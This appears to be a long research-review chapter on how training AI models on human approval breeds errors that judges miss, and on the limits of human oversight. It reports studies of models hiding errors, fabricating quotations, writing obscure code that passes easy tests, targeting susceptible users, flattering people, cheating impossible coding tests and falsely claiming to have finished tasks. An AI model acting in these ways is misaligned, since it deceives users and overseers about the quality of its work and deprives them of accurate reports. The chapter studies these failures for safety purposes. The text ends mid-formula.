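The example takes approval rates as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes in detail how judges might approve the wrong thing because they see only part of what the system did. In its main illustration, an AI agent installs graphics software on a user's computer, and the judge then reads the log file. The agent can discard error messages, so a failed installation may leave no trace. A judge who finds nothing in the log about a package has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. If the judge thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure gets a better rating than a visible one, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors.

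Their general result needs two quantities. The *true value* of a way of behaving is how good its outcomes are on average. Its *apparent value* is how good the judge would expect them to be, given only what the judge can see. The judge overrates some outcomes and underrates others, so

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Ideal RLHF would produce the behaviour that looks best to the judge. If that behaviour is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then switching from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. This increases the left-hand side of the equation, and the right-hand side can increase only if overestimation goes up, underestimation goes down, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*, a term that implies no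 intention on the system's part. They call a decrease in underestimation *overjustification*, because the system gives up some real value to avoid being underrated. An agent does this when it fills the log with details to satisfy a sceptical judge who would rather not read them. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Case B shows both failures if we treat the approval rates as the judge's confidence that an answer is correct. A model that always answers correctly has a true value of 1 and an apparent value of 0.8, so the judge underestimates it by 0.2. A model that always gives the subtly wrong answer has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 0.9. Switching from the first model to the second raises overestimation from 0 to 0.9 and lowers underestimation from 0.2 to 0. The theorem does not apply to Case A, because there the correct answer also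 looks best.

Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for a blind spot they know about, using small simulations with an artificial judge. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four settings. A version that took account of what the judge could see and believe found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal which behaviour the judge would prefer.

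### Over-optimisation

Case B after the second round is an example of over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher measured reward still means better outputs. Researchers had often seen this before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people for enough ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

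The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty above). The first term is the early gain and the second is the growing cost of exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data with *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the best score for a given distance. It acted much like stopping the training early, though they warned that this result could depend on their settings.

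*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate proxy. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged the results.

These experiments measure the gap between a proxy and its judge, but not the gap between the judge and the truth, because the stand-in judge defines what counts as good. Larger reward models and more ratings help with the gap between proxy and judge. In Case B that gap does not exist, because the reward is exactly the judges' approval rate, and accuracy still collapses.

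In a recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data improves the score less than the one before. Their theory also implies that developers should let the model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. The same pattern held slightly less neatly in a set of tests with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's own ranking. Random disagreement of this kind tends to average out as ratings accumulate, but a blind spot that all the judges share won't, because every new rating repeats it.

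### A model that learned to get a "Yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran an experiment close to the constructed example, with a language model as the judge. They trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. For each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward, which is the log-approval reward from the formula above. In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model itself at its current stage of training, and it had no access to the true answers.

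At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in a comparison run that rewarded true correctness. But when the researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising and accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated or described as "the only logical conclusion" without being worked out. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these phrases exploited a tendency of the evaluator to agree.

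The experiment resembles Case B. Approval and accuracy rose together for a long stretch, then accuracy collapsed and the reward did not reflect the drop. The early success deserves as much weight as the collapse, because for much of training, approval from a judge with no access to the answers was nearly as good a training signal as the correct answers. Stopping before the collapse would have kept the gain, but choosing when to stop required known answers.

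When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four different models, the collapse still occurred, because the model being trained found formulas that most of the judges endorsed. Averaging over judges lowers an error's approval rate only if some of them recognise the error. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it for just 1% prevented the collapse with only a slight loss, which matters for the use of audits.

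The evaluators were small language models, and they ended up endorsing solutions that a person would be very unlikely to accept. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism, but showing that people would be fooled in the same way requires experiments with human judges. It also tested only one narrow kind of task, and training continued much longer than a developer with access to the answers would have chosen.

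### Do errors gather where reviewers are least likely to look?

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a very high-stakes case. Some researchers hope to use AI agents to work out how to make the next, more capable generation of agents safe. People would then decide whether to release those agents based on an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely those agents are to be free of hidden aims.

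Bowkis and colleagues start their argument from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. Looking right is weak evidence of being right on these tasks, so training on reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and further training could make those errors increasingly hard to spot. Human researchers also write for reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think approval shapes the work of AI agents more strongly.

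In Case A, the remaining errors became harder to catch, but fewer errors got past the judges. This supports the claim about where errors gather, but that claim alone doesn't show that automated research is more dangerous than human research. That conclusion also requires that automated research leave more undetected errors overall, or that reviewers trust it more than it deserves. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research *could* contain more errors than comparable human work. Their examples are errors that somebody caught. For instance, they cite company figures in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing its task in 29% of samples. These figures show that current systems make such errors, but they are poor evidence about errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many of the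 errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

The paper's other reasons for expecting trouble do not depend on selection in the same way. Agents may make the unfamiliar "alien mistakes" mentioned earlier. They may also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Even if reviewers catch the same share of errors, ten times as much work will contain ten times as many missed errors. And some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

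Correlated errors are a partial exception. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if they are independent, but 20% if they all rest on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. Agents can share assumptions because they share training data and internal parameters, which is unrelated to approval. But agents trained against the same reward model also inherit its biases, so selection can cause some of the correlation. Better ratings would help with that part of the problem but do little about the volume of work or the unfamiliar mistakes.

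Approval is seldom the only influence on which errors remain, because in most fields later experiments or failures in practice expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers working on very capable systems cannot count on this, because the failure that exposes the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. Failures in everyday use are less dangerous, but the mistakes behind them can still be corrected late. A tenant who relies on the wrong summary of a break clause may not discover the mistake until years after the developers last used the paralegal's ratings.

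## Do people become worse judges of a system trained on their approval?

Researchers can test whether training on approval makes errors harder for real people to catch by showing them a model's answers from before and after the training and comparing their verdicts with answers known to be correct. When Wen and colleagues did this, their judges accepted many more wrong answers after the training than before. A second group then found serious faults in part of the experiment. When they corrected these, similar training made the model much more accurate. Both results can be right because the two groups trained their models under different conditions.

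### Judging the same model before and after RLHF

In most earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers had prompted or trained a model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would mislead people when nobody intended it to. They chose a reading task and a programming task, both with known answers but hard enough for a hurried person to misjudge.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program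 counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They taught the models the tasks from examples, then trained them further by reinforcement learning, using two rewards for reading and one for programming. The first reading reward came from a model trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. The second came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two models and pick the better answer.

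For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its automatic tests, because judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

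The 35 reading judges were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programming judges were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run them. The researchers had dismissed applicants who were careless or agreed with everything. They did not tell the judges which version of the model had produced an output, never showed anyone the same question twice, and paid more for correct verdicts. Judges rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

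A false positive rate can rise just because training has removed the obvious errors, as in Case A of the previous section. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They deliberately included many such questions in their sample of 250, so each comparison uses about 100 of them. A rise in this rate means that people had become more willing to accept wrong answers to the same questions.

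| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy hardly improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up misjudging 58.5% of the outputs, which is worse than random guessing.

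The judges tried at least as hard with the trained model as before. Programming judges spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 seconds before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Reading judges used their full three minutes in both conditions. In the classic experiments on complacency, people could find the faults whenever they looked for them, but these judges found fewer faults even though they looked as hard as before.

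The error rate rose for 71% of the judges with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, because it depends on only ten people and barely passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049).

### What the judges let through

One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. Both before and after training, the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. Before training, it gave a loose general argument for this answer. Afterwards, it gave a long "quotation" full of economic figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. A judge agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

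The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Some of its early arguments also switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which judges noticed easily. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical faults more subtle. Some quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, so a judge who looked up the quotation would find it there.

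The programs changed in a similar way. In one example, the model's earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and its later one only 26.8%. But judges could easily find the earlier program's mistake because its main check was in a separate, clearly named function. The later one used complicated nested loops, so its judges gave up on following the logic and wrote tests instead, all of which it passed. Across the sample, incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer separate functions, a more complex structure, and fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

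The model never saw the judges' own tests during training, but it had been rewarded for passing easy tests, and the judges' tests were also easy. It is therefore not very surprising that wrong programs got through. The more worrying finding is that the programs became harder to read, even though nobody had rewarded that. This took away the judges' other way of finding mistakes, which was reading the code.

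To check that the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained versions of both models with different rewards. They rewarded the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Judges assessed these versions on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, which suggests that the training method was working, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards.

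Accuracy rose in both tasks, but approval rose only slightly in one and fell in the other. A developer comparing versions by approval could easily have discarded a better model. Training had not rewarded the reading model for explaining its answers well, so its arguments were often unconvincing and judges tended to choose "unsure". In programming, the judges became more confident and their confidence matched the results better.

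### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote the critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment. When they reran its reading task, their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting version that Wen and colleagues had released answered B in 88.5% of cases. These results led Chandna and colleagues to examine the code.

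Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument written by the model in training. It did not receive the passage, so it could not check the argument against the text. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, less than a tenth of the average length. The researchers used GPT-4o to assess whether these openings contained enough information to settle the question. It classified 88.6% of those used in training and 86.4% of those set aside for validation as insufficient. GPT-4o may have misclassified some, but it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full text, so these estimates are probably close.

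For most questions, the model could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. Selection harms accuracy when judges prefer wrong answers, but here the judge could assess almost nothing except how an argument sounded. The task did not allow the model to reply that it lacked the information, so the best way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively for a guess.

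Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original training with the general reward model and, like Wen and colleagues, found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 could not process texts of that length. They also had the model reason before it answered, and they changed the reward model's instructions to indicate which quotations matched the passage word for word. After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

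A further run kept the new model and instructions but again left text out of the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages explain most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the model still lacked the information it needed. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its instructions, which Chandna and colleagues did not test separately.

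Wen and colleagues' reading model did improve when they rewarded correct answers directly, which complicates the critique. Unless they gave it more of the passage in that run, it must have learned something useful from the shortened texts or from clues in the answers themselves. In that case, a better reward might have helped even with most of the text missing.

The critique is weaker on programming. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or repeat the human study, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. Each of their training runs took eight specialised processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

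### Was the missing information a mistake or a model of real judges?

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately given the reward model no passage to check, because they wanted to simulate supervision by people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They added that shortening texts is common in training software, and that many companies can't afford the computing power for long ones, even if the largest can. They stood by their description of the behaviour as unintended, because they had neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded them for deceiving people. But they accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper had not mentioned these design choices.

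The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model it was training. Raters often judge an answer without opening the document behind it, and someone who compares two long research reports without following any of the references is in much the same position as that reward model. But a developer would have little reason to train a model to answer questions about a text it couldn't see, at least without allowing it to answer that it couldn't see the text. The human judges also had the whole passage, though only for three minutes, so they were better informed than the reward model that was supposed to represent people like them.

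Both sides' results indicate that the effect of training depends on whether the reward can distinguish true answers from merely plausible ones. When it can't, training can make wrong answers more convincing, and people who check them with the same effort accept more of them. The critique does not challenge the human verdicts behind this conclusion. When the model and the reward model both have the information needed to settle the question, the same kind of training can greatly improve accuracy. The experiments therefore do not support a general claim that RLHF makes people worse judges.

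Neither group measured how well people catch the corrected model's errors. The model is 72% accurate, so it still gives 28 wrong answers in every 100. If people accepted 70.2% of those, as they did after the original training, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100. By the same rough calculation, people in the original experiment accepted about 22 before training and 35 after it. These estimates combine rates from different models and questions, so they only illustrate how people could be much worse at catching the remaining errors and still accept slightly fewer errors overall. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how serious those errors are and whether people check less carefully as the model gets better.

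It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models, which can solve many problems that these small ones could not but may also argue better for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested only two tasks, one level of skill in each, and right-or-wrong verdicts. They also pointed out that the same answers may mislead developers who spot-check a model.

### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment reveals much about standard training with paid raters. They do not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

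Paid raters follow instructions, and an employer can check their work against known answers. Users choose what to rate, often without checking it, and the answer may concern their own health, work or relationships. Training can also exploit users' tendency to approve of answers that agree with them, which averaging does not correct. When two paid raters disagree about the same answer, their ratings partly cancel out, but two users with opposite opinions may each give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

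In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in situations based on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them, and behaved normally with everyone else.

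An overall catch rate would reveal very little about such a model. A trial with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of the susceptible 2%, and professional testers may be even less likely to belong to that group. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other AI models to filter out harmful outputs. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a susceptible minority. Because the researchers decided how their simulated users would react, it can't establish how large that minority is among real users or how strongly they would reward such behaviour.

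### What OpenAI knew before releasing its GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, described at the start, is an example with real users. Its fault was *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the new reward from users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the problem.

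Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations and user trial were favourable, but some expert testers were uneasy. They were more concerned about the model's tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

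The most favourable human evidence therefore came from people much like those whose ratings had helped to train the model. The evidence was new because these users were judging a new version, but they probably shared the earlier raters' liking for agreement. The expert testers had a different task and came closer to noticing the fault. In its shorter post, OpenAI added that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and so had taken too little account of how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

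The case is reassuring in one respect, because people recognised sycophancy this strong within days of the release, once enough of them were using the model. A milder form would be harder for any one user to notice. When a chatbot endorses a mistaken belief the user already holds, nothing in the answer looks wrong to that user.

However, sycophancy is one of the easier faults to measure if developers decide to look for it. A tester can ask the same question twice, claiming opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Anthropic says Opus 4.7 has low rates of sycophancy. According to the company, when users or instructions pressed the model to contradict its own assessment, it was more honest than Opus 4.6 but less firm than Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. These are Anthropic's assessments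 of its own products, but they suggest that sycophancy need not increase with each new model.

### How much training still depends on approval?

Approval matters less to the training of language models than it did when RLHF was the main method of improving them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF with two alternatives. In one, an AI model replaces the human raters. In the other, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Developers often combine these methods, but the leading companies do not usually publish the proportions, so outsiders cannot say precisely how much of a current model's behaviour comes from approval.

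Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then has the same blind spots as the judge, and the model can learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly. If the AI judge learned from human ratings, people's approval still influences the result indirectly.

Automatic checks are a bigger change, because a wrong answer no longer earns a reward by being convincing. But Wang and colleagues note that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can guess correctly and invent the reasoning. The invented reasoning may be harmless to someone who needs only the answer, but it can still mislead a student who learns the method from it or an engineer who applies that method to a new case.

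One useful way to think about which tasks remain is Bowkis and colleagues' contrast between the fuzzy tasks described in the previous section and "crisp" ones, which have clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though it is hard to write down exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in this group, and think people can give a reliable training signal for it. They think models are currently good at such tasks mainly because they were trained on similar ones, with feedback from people or from the models' own criticism. They doubt that the skill simply carried over from mathematics and code.

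Training on approval is most likely to cause problems on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. These include making research judgments, giving advice whose consequences take months to appear, and writing long reports that nobody has time to check against their sources. Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model's judgment on fuzzy ones, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, developers cannot measure that improvement directly without a reliable way to evaluate the work.

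Even a checkable task usually contains decisions that no program checks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tests another model for dangerous behaviour. A program can confirm that the agent's code runs, but the agent also decides which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what it finds and how to present the results. These decisions all affect what readers conclude.

Approval also affects which models people use. Wen and colleagues observe that companies use ratings such as those from Chatbot Arena to train, evaluate and advertise their models. Choosing the best-liked of several candidate models also selects for approval, though only weakly if there are few candidates. Approval affected the GPT-4o update at both stages, because users' ratings contributed to its training and a favourable user trial contributed to its release.

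### When the judge is a set of tests

Recent models also claim to have done work they haven't done. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the report released with the model, describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task, and it falsely claimed to have finished it 29% of the time, the rate mentioned in the previous section. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

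GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on any of Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour. In a separate comparison based on records of its staff's coding work, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more prone to misbehave than GPT-5.4 Thinking, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. For example, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own.

Anthropic measures something slightly different, which is how often a model tries to cheat the tests when it faces an impossible coding task. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary of that document, reproduces the results with and without an instruction not to cheat:

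| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Told not to cheat | 25.0% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 12.5% |

*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos Preview, gives the same figures for that model and for Opus 4.6. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 attempts in each condition. If so, the differences in the first row could easily be due to chance, since 45% and 37.5% would be 18 and 15 attempts. Chance is much less likely to explain the drop from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7. That drop suggests that the model can often avoid cheating when asked, and that users can get more honest work from it by adding a sentence to their instructions.

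These figures are weaker evidence about human approval than they may appear. A model that cheats on a coding task may be exploiting flaws in the tests, and a programmer who reads the code might notice immediately. A false claim to have finished a task is addressed to a person, so it is closer to what Wen and colleagues studied. But neither company's figures show which part of the training produced the behaviour, and rewards from automatic tests could have contributed as much as human ratings.

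The figures also don't measure how many of the false claims a user would have believed. The testers knew that every claim of success was false because the tasks were impossible, so they could count these claims without anyone having to judge the work. A programmer with an ordinary task has to work out whether the model succeeded from the code, the test results and the model's own account of what it did.

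## Does more careful reviewing still catch the errors?

A reviewer can miss an error because they didn't check carefully, or because they did and still couldn't recognize it. Most remedies for over-reliance aim to make people check more carefully. They still help with errors that any attentive person would notice, but training on human approval leaves a higher proportion of errors that attentive people miss.

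### Not looking and not being able to tell

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that someone overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Self-control here includes paying attention. Someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles may get so bored that their mind wanders, however much they know about vehicles. Another reviewer may study every output closely but not know enough to recognise a mistake.

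As a rough calculation,

catch rate = share of wrong outputs examined properly × share of those that the reviewer recognises.

A reviewer who properly examines half of the wrong outputs and recognises 90% of the errors in them catches 45% of the errors overall. Examining 90% of the wrong outputs would raise that to 81%. If the reviewer can recognise only 20% of the errors, the same increase in attention raises the catch rate from 10% to 18%. Training on approval tends to make errors harder for reviewers to recognise, as it did for Wen and colleagues' judges, who tried as hard as before but missed more errors.

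Whether someone can recognise an error also depends on their time and tools. The paralegal with three minutes per lease never opened the appendix on page 40, but a colleague with an hour might have found the mistake easily. Careful reviewing is most useful against errors that raters missed because they were hurried. It is least useful when neither the raters nor the later reviewer can settle the question. Looking things up may not be enough, since Recchia and colleagues found that people who researched answers online became more confident even in wrong ones.

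### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors and pilots use checklists in this way, and some doctors deliberately pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on people working with AI. One group had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

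The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For the rest, the researchers made it overlook that ingredient and suggest replacing another one. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestions immediately with a simple explanation. The results for choosing the ingredient when the AI was wrong were:

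| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing it. Across all questions, however, people with forcing functions got 57% right, almost the same as the 56% with explanations alone. Without AI, they got 42% right. People also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions. The benefit on the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

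The most relevant finding for approval-selected errors is that 49% of people without AI could identify something visible in the picture that the AI had overlooked. A forcing function can only help people use knowledge they already have. If just 10% could have found the right answer alone, making everyone think harder would have helped much less.

Deciding first may still have an advantage over the other two steps. Someone who notes the break clause's conditions before opening the summary has formed a view that the summary's wording could not influence. This should help when the model's presentation makes an error convincing, and help less when the question is too hard for the reader. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing functions, so their experiment does not show whether deciding first is better.

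A later study with a language model was less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer colleagues' questions about matters such as leave and travel, using a reference document and an answer suggested by the model. In four of each person's eight tasks, the suggestion sounded relevant but the document did not support it. Each participant had one forcing function on half of the tasks. It made them write their own answer first, read the document first, or look at highlighted passages that resembled the suggestion.

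Wrong suggestions lowered the quality of the final answers, and the forcing functions did not significantly reduce this harm. But participants used only 13% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 92% of correct ones, so there was little over-reliance to prevent. With 34 people, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

Its examples show how a forcing function can fail even when people write their own answer first, because they may then replace it with the model's wrong answer or combine the two. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the model's answer, they replaced this with its unsupported claim that the employee's benefits might be reduced. Another response repeated the model's claim that an employee could of course use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, then gave the document's instruction to use their own card.

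These employees were practising a kind of work that companies use to produce training data. In real use, a wrong answer the reviewer misses becomes an example for the next model to imitate, so a weak forcing function would affect later models as well as current users.

### Practising on failures

Another remedy is to let operators experience automation failures during training. In one experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. People who had seen the aid fail on rare occasions during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate complacency. Those who followed false recommendations tended to be highly complacent, which suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem.

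The effect of such training can be narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also tested 24 people. During training, some experienced the aid missing faults, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced missed faults relied less on the aid's alarms and overlooked fewer faults when it gave none. But they trusted its diagnoses as much as before and were just as likely to follow wrong ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a broader review, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which is compatible with these partial improvements.

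When training reviewers to catch approval-selected errors, the choice of examples matters a great deal. If trainers use errors that reviewers have already caught, reviewers mostly practise what they can already do. Trainers could instead use errors that reviewers approved and an independent expert later found, and explain which clues revealed each one. This would teach reviewers to recognise mistakes they had been unable to see, which a forcing function can't do. But if developers then trained the model on these reviewers' verdicts, the lesson would go out of date, because the errors that survived would be ones it had not covered.

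### Rare errors and the price of attention

People become worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists study this by having people search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In the first experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are often this rare in real screening. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

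Psychologists have suggested that this effect may occur because people who rarely find a target give up sooner, need more evidence before they call something a target, or direct less attention to features a target would have. The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found no reliable benefit from giving people feedback on where they had looked.

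These results make the evidence for forcing functions less reassuring. The AI in the meal experiment was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the success of forcing functions there does not show that they would work when one answer in a hundred is wrong. However, judging a written argument is different from searching a picture, so the miss rates for weapons or letters are not estimates of how often reviewers of text would miss errors.

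Employers might try to restore attention by paying for accuracy, but Bastani and Cachon showed that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extended their result, and a simple version of the model explains it. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p* and the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. The reviewer catches a share *e* of the errors, at a personal cost of e²/2, and receives a payment *R* for every output that ends up correct. On average the reviewer gains

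R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2.

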